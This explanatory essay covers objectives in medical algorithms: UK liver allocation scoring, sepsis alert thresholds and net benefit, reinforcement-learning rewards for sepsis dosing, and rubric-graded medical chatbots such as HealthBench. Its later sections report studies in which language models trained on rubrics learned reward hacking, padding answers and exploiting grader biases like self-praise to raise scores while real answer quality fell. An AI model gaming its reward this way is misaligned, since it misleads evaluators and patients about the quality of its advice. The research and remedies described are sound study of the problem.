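The scheme aimed to gain more years of life from transplanted livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Allen and colleagues found that waiting-list deaths fell significantly in the first two years, that patients lived longer after joining the list, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse.

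The score's contribution to this is harder to determine. The UK moved from regional to national sharing on the same day, so a very sick patient in one region could now receive a liver from another region. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, along with better predictions of need, explains the improvement. A national scheme that ranked patients by need might have done as well. Ranking by benefit did better than ranking by need in the simulations, but they could only estimate who would have lived.

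Later figures are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 monitoring report gives ranges across groups of patients, divided by the year they joined the list.

| Outcome for adults on the non-urgent list | Before the scheme | Since March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill for a transplant within one year | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Died or became too ill for a transplant within two years | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

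In the scheme's best years, far fewer patients died or became too ill for a transplant than under the old system, but in its worst year it did no better. The pandemic makes comparison difficult, because the health service stopped offering livers by score for more than three months in 2020 and four centres closed temporarily the following winter. The share of patients who received a transplant within a year of joining the list also varied, from 59% to 74%, and was 61% for those who joined in 2023/24.

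One-year survival after a transplant was not significantly different before and after 2018. This is reassuring about the operations themselves, but one year is too short to test whether the scheme gets more years of life from each liver.

### When cancer appeared to help

The models also made a mistake unrelated to the five-year limit. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to it in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. If two patients on the waiting list were identical except that one had liver cancer, the models predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, which lowered that patient's score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

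The cause was probably that the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or had healthier livers, so each model could have been fairly accurate for its own group. The problem arose when the software ranked everyone on one list. It appeared only when someone put the same patient through both models, so nobody could find it by reading either model's weights. Developers can test for this before launch by inventing a patient, changing one fact at a time and asking a clinician whether the result makes sense.

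NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion with the scheme's monitoring committee, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, although inpatient status had a statistically significant link with survival in the data. Earlier, in September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed how many patients appeared on the liver ranking, and the error lasted eight days.

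### What patients said the score left out

NHS Blood and Transplant asked patients for their views in a formal review of the scheme. Seven patient organisations replied together in April 2025, and 103 people signed their statement within a week. The statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), accepts that fewer people had died while waiting for a transplant. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood.

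Their main complaint was that the score ignored quality of life. One patient, who waited more than three years, became too ill to work and spent the days napping on a sofa, said "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another itched so badly that she could hardly sleep and feared ending up in a psychiatric hospital. Some patients reported suicidal thoughts. The charities also asked the health service to count years of life beyond the fifth and to review the weight given to age. They wanted independent experts to check the calculation, and the health service to publish it in a form patients could understand.

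The score subtracts every day a patient would survive without a transplant at full value, even if she would spend it exhausted. Suppose instead that a day on the waiting list is worth 0.4 of a healthy day and a day after a transplant is worth 0.9. These weights are invented, though formal methods exist for asking people to set them. Applied to the Edinburgh medians, they give the older patient a gain of 1,334 quality-adjusted days and the younger one 1,071, which cuts the gap from 624 days to 263. If the younger patient's symptoms were so bad that a day of waiting was worth only 0.1, the two gains would be almost equal.

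Weighting for quality of life can push disabled people down the list. If the younger patient had a lasting disability that a transplant could not cure, and someone rated her days after the transplant at 0.6, her score would drop from 1,071 to 599. Weighting only for suffering caused by the liver disease could avoid this, but it would need a reliable measure of such suffering, and the charities acknowledged that quality of life is hard to compare between patients with different conditions.

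### The review's answer

PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, describes the review committee's draft recommendations, which would change the scheme's goal from benefit to need. The new score would use more than UKELD to measure need and could include quality of life, although the committee found no well-tested way to measure it in this setting. Age would no longer count as an "unadjusted variable". Patients would be able to appeal against their priority and use a tool to calculate their own scores. Patients with cancer and variant syndromes would join a single system, with extra points for certain diagnoses.

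Returning to need would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the existing score already mostly measures need. The bigger change is that age would no longer count, so two patients with a UKELD of 56 would start with equal priority, whether they were 30 or 65. But if the older patient is likely to die sooner, ignoring age could bring back the higher death rate among older people that the 2018 scheme had removed. Narayanan and colleagues dislike dropping age altogether, though they think it might be easier to defend to the public. They suggest collecting better data, or limiting how far the ages of recipients can depart from a mix that society considers fair. Setting such limits would at least require someone to state openly what a fair mix is.

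PSC Support welcomed the draft but would accept a need-based score only if it included more than the risk of death. A simple severity score would still put a patient who cannot sleep because of itching behind one with worse blood tests. The charity also asked hospitals to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system had proved fair, because some doctors had used these livers to help patients the score ranked low.

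In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. The allocation policy that had taken effect in October still described benefit as the basis for offering livers to most adults. In December, the organisation's medical director announced that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter about cancer patients, would lead its implementation (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). PSC Support had reason to press for a timetable, because some changes to the scheme that advisers had agreed had not been made after more than five years.

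## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Unlike the supply of donor livers, the number of alerts a hospital can raise is not fixed, so whoever sets up an alert has to choose the level of predicted risk that triggers it. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and we can't determine that from patient records alone.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. At least 350,000 American adults with sepsis die in hospital each year, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore use software that updates each patient's risk score about every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes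 a cut-off.

Suppose the software monitors 1,000 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis. It raises alerts for 180 patients, including 23 of the 70 with sepsis. Its *sensitivity*, the share of cases it catches, is therefore 23 out of 70, or 33%. It misses the other 47 cases and raises 157 false alarms.

Developers usually summarise accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. It depends only on how the software ranks patients, so it ignores how serious each kind of mistake is. If the only output is alert or no alert, as here, the AUC is 0.58. A different tool that caught 58 of the 70 cases but raised 624 false alarms would also have an AUC of 0.58. To choose between them, a hospital must decide whether finding 35 more cases is worth 467 more false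 alarms.

### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has sepsis, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If a patient's chance of having sepsis is *p*, treatment has an expected benefit of *p* × B and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × H. It is worth giving when

*p × B > (1 − p) × H*

which rearranges to

*p > H / (H + B)*

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the benefit of treating a real case is nine times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule and notes that the ratio of harm to benefit is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

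In 2006 Vickers and Elkin turned this rule into a way of judging software, called decision curve analysis, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. They calculate a *net benefit*:

*net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)*

Here TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and *p* the threshold. Since *p*/(1 − *p*) equals H/B, the formula converts false alarms into the same unit as cases caught. The table shows the results for the 1,000 patients.

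| Threshold | False alarms considered as bad as one missed case | Follow the software | Alert on everyone | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 14.7 | **21.1** | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | **5.6** | −33.3 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −16.3 | −162.5 | **0** |

The last three columns give the net benefit per 1,000 patients, with the best option in bold. The patients and alerts are the same in every row, and only the value judgement changes.

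The software is better than having no alerts when the threshold is below 12.8%, the share of its alerts that are correct. It is better than alerting on everyone when the threshold is above 5.7%, the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis (47 of 820). For someone whose threshold is outside that range, alerting on everyone or on no one would be better than using these alerts, at least at this cut-off.

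### The Epic Sepsis Model

The example closely follows a real system's results. Epic, which makes patient-record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

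Many of the correct alerts could have made little difference, because only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. The hospital would have had about 33 false alarms for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

The researchers used a cut-off score of six, which a hospital committee had chosen from the range of five to eight that Epic suggested. Epic objected that this cut-off was low and would be expected to produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. That is true, but a higher cut-off would have missed even more cases.

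In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked whether the model's scores were high before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

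| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of suspicion as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was correct about as often as picking patients at random. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors were already worried. A lactate test doesn't prove that a doctor suspected sepsis, and less information is available early in a stay, so the last row may somewhat understate the model's performance. Epic replied that other hospitals had published good results with the model, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

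### Sepsis software in 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the old version in all four. For predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was.

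In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by running the new version at Mass General Brigham's hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The model's AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used to train it. The AUC stayed about as high when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

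In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a rival system from the company Bayesian Health. The company had aimed to show, with 95% confidence, that the system caught more than 80% of sepsis cases. It caught 185 of 233, or 79.4%, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 74.2%. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the evidence as a whole, according to the summary in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026). A case counted as caught if the system flagged it within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so some flags may have come too late to help.

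The two percentages that set the useful range in the worked example can be calculated for these systems too.

| System and hospitals | Cases caught | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Other patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 33% | 12% | 5.4% |
| Epic version 2, Michigan | 60% | 13% | 2.0% |
| Epic version 2, Oregon | 60% | 26% | 3.0% |
| Epic version 2, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 11% | 0.7% |
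| Bayesian Health, four hospitals | 79% | 19% | 0.7% |

The studies defined sepsis differently and used different cut-offs, so the table can't show which product is best. But the newer systems are useful to people with a wider range of values, mainly because fewer of the patients without alerts have sepsis. Someone with a threshold of 3% should have ignored the old model at Michigan and alerted on everyone, but could reasonably use the new one. Someone with a threshold of 30% should still prefer no alerts to any of the systems as the hospitals ran them.

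The Michigan figures for the new version also leave out 30% of sepsis cases. Those patients met the definition within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, and the model's scores are unreliable without one. Including them would reduce the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%.

### Putting numbers on H and B

A spokesman for Bayesian Health, quoted by CIDRAP, said that missing a single case of sepsis is "catastrophic". The company's system missed 48 cases in its test. Taken literally, the spokesman's claim would make B so large that hospitals should treat every patient. To set a usable threshold, someone has to estimate how much good an alert does.

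One way to weigh missed cases against false alarms is to count deaths. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the Michigan part of the 2026 study died within 30 days. Dutta and colleagues cite evidence that each hour's delay in treatment raises mortality by 4%. If an alert gets a patient treated an hour earlier, it lowers the risk of death by about 0.4 percentage points, or one life saved per 250 correct alerts. A threshold of 10% then implies that a false alarm does as much harm as a 1 in 2,250 chance of death. A threshold of 5% implies 1 in 4,750, and 20% implies 1 in 1,000. Few people could say confidently which of these is closest to the truth.

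The estimate of B is also uncertain. CIDRAP reports that each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%. For a patient with a 90% chance of surviving, losing 8% of that chance means a fall of about seven percentage points. That is about 18 times the fall implied by the other figure, although the percentage is only twice as large. The 8% figure may apply only to the sickest patients. Using it for everyone, with the same harm from a false alarm, would lower a 10% threshold to 0.6%.

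An alert may also save much less than an hour. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one trial in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics by 42 minutes, and another in which an alert cut it by four minutes. In a third trial, described in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, an alert for septic shock did not materially change how soon patients got antibiotics. If the doctor has already ordered treatment, B is close to zero.

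H depends on what staff do when an alert appears. A nurse's quick look at a patient takes a few minutes. Antibiotics can have side effects, and *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* warns that screening may increase antibiotic use and the risk of antibiotic-resistant infections. A hospital could therefore set a low threshold for the quick look and a much higher one for starting antibiotics.

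A hospital can also ask clinicians how many patients they would treat to reach one who has sepsis. An answer of ten means a treatment threshold of 10% risk. But clinicians and patients have different things at stake. A doctor who misses a case may face blame, while the side effects of an unnecessary drug fall on the patient, and resistant infections may harm people who had no say in the decision. A patient who once had a bad reaction to antibiotics might reasonably want a higher threshold than her doctor does. Formal preference surveys can measure such differences.

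### When staff stop listening

False alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many of them start to dismiss alerts, including correct ones. In the worked example with a 10% threshold, the 157 false alarms cancel out the value of 17.4 of the 23 cases caught. If every alert still interrupts someone but staff dismiss more than about a quarter of the correct ones, the system does more harm than good.

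Counting patients understates the number of interruptions, because one patient can set off many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When they counted each patient once, using the highest score, there were six false alarms for every correct one and the AUC was 0.86. When they evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the ratio rose to 24 to one and the AUC fell to 0.62.

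One remedy is to mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of muting, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then blocks the correct alert. Adding a patient to a watch list for the rest of the stay might work better. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one that began at any time during the stay.

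These studies counted alerts but did not measure how staff's responses changed as alerts increased, so readers cannot estimate the harm from alert fatigue from their results. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a system in which 60% of alerts are correct might strike a reasonable balance, but every system in the table above is well below 60%.

### Objections to net benefit

The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, although the twentieth in a shift probably does more damage than the first. It also gives every correct alert the same value, whether it comes six hours before the doctor notices anything or an hour after. A full decision analysis could include these differences, but *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* argues that such analyses are too unwieldy for routine use. One simple fix is to count only the alerts that arrive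 before treatment, as the 183 patients at Michigan illustrate. This change alone can reverse the conclusion of an analysis.

A more basic objection is that H and B are impossible to measure in most applications. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* acknowledges this, but the formula needs only the ratio between them. Researchers can also plot net benefit across a range of thresholds and let readers choose their own threshold.

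This works only if the range includes the thresholds readers might hold, and researchers often choose the range themselves. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, on bleeding after tonsil surgery, tested thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because these were above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. One of the possible responses it listed was to watch patients more closely. If that takes few enough resources and does little enough harm, the right threshold could be below the usual rate, in which case watching everyone would be better than watching no one.

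Even a hospital that has agreed on a threshold can't always enter it into the software. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 10 does not mean a 10% risk. Staff have to find the score at which one in ten of their own past patients developed sepsis, and that score won't be the same at every hospital. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

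## Writing rewards and rubrics for systems that recommend treatment

Software that recommends treatment needs an objective that ranks the options, unlike an alert, which flags a patient and leaves the treatment to staff. When treatment continues over hours or days, developers usually use a reward calculated from what happened to the patient. A language model's advice rarely has a recorded outcome, so developers often grade the text with a rubric instead. In both cases the software may raise its score without helping the patient, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

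### A reward for being alive at 90 days

In intensive care, patients with sepsis often get fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), a team from Imperial College London and several American institutions presented the AI Clinician, software that learned a dosing policy from old hospital records.

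Every four hours, the software places the patient in one of 750 states, each a group of similar medical measurements. It then picks one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is none. The reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The software estimates from the records how patients in each state fared after each treatment, then works backwards to find the treatment with the highest expected reward.

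Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), whose team included three of the AI Clinician's creators, built a very similar model in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The final reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, and it shrank by 5% with each four-hour step. This kind of discounting is standard, but it has an ethical effect because it makes later deaths count less. The penalty for a death is 74 points if the patient's record lasts 24 hours and only 51 if it lasts 52 hours. The model therefore scores better if a dying patient spends another day in intensive care, regardless of what that day is like for her.

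A reward based only on survival gives the same score to a patient who walks home and one who is still on a ventilator at 90 days and can't recognise her family. It counts a patient who refused life support and died in comfort as a failure. Patients' wishes can also distort what the software learns. If doctors stop vasopressors because a dying man has asked them to, the record shows a low dose followed by a death. Unless the software has data on his request, it will count his case as evidence against low doses.

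In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended their reward against critics who wanted one based partly on blood pressure. They pointed to trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival, and said they chose 90-day survival because it "is what matters to patients". This is a good reason to prefer survival to blood pressure, but it doesn't show that survival is the only thing that matters to patients.

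### Learning from other people's decisions

The AI Clinician had the same problem as the pneumonia model because it learned from doses that doctors had chosen, often for reasons missing from the data. Drugs can look harmful because sicker patients get more of them. Gottesman and colleagues found that their software tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The software had almost no data on what happens without that treatment, so it rated minimal treatment above the option with known bad results.

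The AI Clinician's creators limited this problem by allowing only doses that doctors gave fairly often. Still, in 237 of the 750 states, 5% or less of the recorded decisions matched the software's recommendation, so there was little evidence for those states.

The treatments a system can choose from also affect its recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues built a version that could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation far more often than doctors did, because it could identify patients who needed more help but had no other treatment to recommend. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

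Checking a policy against old records is harder still. One common method, importance sampling, gives weight only to patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have done. If doctors agree with the software 70% of the time, the chance that they agree on all 13 decisions in a patient's stay is about 1% (0.7^13). Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, and on average only 25 of them counted. Those patients' stays were also unusually short, at about 15 hours compared with an average of 52.

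One version of this method scored never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors as the best policy, because it counted only patients well enough to need neither. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that this result was misleading but argued that their own policy did not benefit from the same bias, since it recommended higher vasopressor doses than doctors gave on average.

The original paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the software recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own model, for a policy of random doses and for a policy of no treatment. When the recommended dose was low, the patients who got far more were mostly the sickest, so they died more often whether or not the recommendation was good.

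Researchers can run a cleaner test on simulated patients, because they can calculate what would really have happened. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment of this kind in which a learned policy did much worse than estimates from past records had predicted. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposes a more direct check, in which clinicians read the courses of treatment a model predicts for individual patients and look for ones that make no medical sense. Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the AI Clinician as nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

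### When small rewards outweigh a death

A reward given only at the end of a long hospital stay gives software little information about which decision helped, so later researchers added smaller rewards along the way. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined factors linked to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the decisions people have made. This avoids inventing weights, but the inferred reward may reproduce doctors' habits along with their good judgement.

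The most prominent recent example is the 2025 OVISS study, which used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to add the drug vasopressin for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Its policy typically started vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, reached 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors had waited until 0.37, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The study estimated that following the policy would cut the odds of death by 19%.

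Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined its reward, which included −20 for a death and +1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose. They warn that many small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for dying, even though each term looks reasonable on its own. If these were the only two terms and there was no discounting, a survivor who came off norepinephrine in one step would score 1, while a patient whose dose fell 22 times, with rises in between, before she died would score 2.

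To rule this out, the penalty for death has to exceed the most a patient could collect in small rewards. If the dose could fall at most 50 times, a penalty of more than 50 would score every survivor above every patient who died. Murray and colleagues recommend testing whether the benefit holds under a reward of this kind. The OVISS researchers tested a reward with equal weights, but that made death count for even less.

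Murray and colleagues also thought the estimated benefit was larger than earlier evidence suggested. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with a range of 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no benefit. The OVISS data lacked important facts, such as which antibiotics patients got and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A fairly modest unrecorded difference between patients could explain the result.

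*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial in which hospitals will follow a strategy of starting vasopressin when the total vasopressor dose reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine. The trial will compare early with late treatment, but it will not test whether software can pick the right moment for each patient.

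### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test language models on 5,000 realistic health conversations. It developed the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, as *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer to each conversation should include or avoid, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

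*score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available*

Meeting a criterion with negative points, such as one for dangerous advice, lowers the score.

OpenAI also had physicians grade a sample of answers using 34 general criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 judgements and found that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Their actual agreement was better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

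### "My baby has a fever"

Suppose a parent types only "My baby has a fever." A fever in a baby under three months old can be an emergency, so a good short answer asks the baby's age and says to get urgent care now if the baby is that young. A long answer covers everything a parent might want to know about fevers, but it puts the urgent advice in the tenth paragraph and never asks the baby's age. The table shows how both answers score on an invented rubric.

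| Criterion | Points available | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Asks how old the baby is | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists warning signs at any age | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Covers fever medicines and doses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Describes common causes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
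| Recommends aspirin | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **32** | **27 (84%)** | **13 (41%)** |

The long answer scores twice as high, though a frightened parent may never reach the tenth paragraph. If the long answer left out the urgent advice, it would still score 59%, higher than the short answer. Every criterion is sensible, and a doctor might well cover all of them in a ten-minute conversation.

The same five words produced a similar result in a real experiment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a small language model trained against medical rubrics gave a reply of about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

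### What training on the score does

That model was a version of Qwen3-4B, and the researchers tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria before and after training. Its score on the detailed criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of score developers usually report, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. Two other language models compared the answers without seeing any rubric and chose the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of pairs.

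The researchers could see the cause before training the model, when they edited its answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change with an ordinary rubric | Change with a regrouped rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
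| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

With the ordinary rubric, mentioning something relevant paid well, while deleting the most important advice made about as much difference as rewording the answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identify grader error as one of two ways this kind of training can go wrong. For example, a grader may give full credit to an answer that meets half of a two-part criterion. When they trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that models can also learn to exploit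 a grader's bias toward irrelevant features, such as self-praise in an answer.

The other problem is the rubric itself, and a better grader can't fix it. In the medical experiment with the strong grader, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

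Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight in their training rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up points across criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency with advice about fluids. When its researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave points only for completing a whole group of criteria, they recovered about a third of the lost quality. Adding up points therefore explains part of the loss, and missing penalties could explain much of the rest.

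These experiments used small models and training rubrics written by language models. Rubrics written by physicians might do less harm, though HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance.

### Remedies

The regrouped rubric in the table of edits combines criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns points only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Training on it raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' points are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing others. In the fever example, grouping the urgent advice with the question about age would cut the long answer's score from 84% to 59%, still above the short answer's 41%.

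Simply making the answers shorter did not work. When the researchers cut their length by 42%, the score on the consensus criteria barely changed.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise padding directly. They divide an answer into sentences and calculate its *precision*, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the ordinary rubric score, an average that stays low if either number is low. Suppose 12 of the 40 sentences in the long fever answer are correct and necessary, and all the sentences in the short one are. The long answer then scores 0.44 and the short one 0.58, which reverses their order under the ordinary rubric score. On HealthBench questions, a model trained on the ordinary rubric score beat the untrained model in only 22.1% of comparisons. A model trained on the new reward won 74.1%,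 and its answers were less than half as long.

But the method counts a sentence as necessary if it helps to meet the rubric. If the long fever answer were cut to its 12 useful sentences, it would score 0.92 and win easily, still without asking the baby's age. The method can't correct a rubric that rewards too much, because it removes only the padding that the rubric doesn't reward.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the best result on the consensus criteria, 66.3, came from a model that learned to imitate a set of example answers, without using the score as a reward. It did about as well as the model trained with the regrouped rubric on the detailed criteria, but lost almost six points on a test of medical exam questions. For a developer who has good example answers, imitation is at least worth trying first.

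OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and penalises longer answers. About a third of its examples come from physicians deliberately looking for models' weaknesses, and it over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* from Becker's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and physicians' answers 43.7. OpenAI designed both the test and the top-scoring product, and *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, from The Decoder, questions how much of the 11-point gain came from the clinical version and how much from the test's design.

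### Whose consensus

A rubric turns many doctors' opinions into one set of points. Suppose 60% of doctors would recommend a screening test to a certain patient and 40% would advise against it. If the rubric follows the majority and gives five points for recommending the test, a model trained on it will learn to recommend the test every time. The rubric leaves out the minority's view, which may be right for a patient who dreads false alarms. Borgohain and Mariathas warn that a single "correct" answer makes it impossible to distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with the minority.

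Their results suggest that much of the disagreement they could explain came from missing or ambiguous information in the conversation. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was. Disagreement over unclear cases is less troubling because describing the cases better might remove some of it without overruling anyone. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and because the graders were all physicians, their agreement can't show what patients would want.

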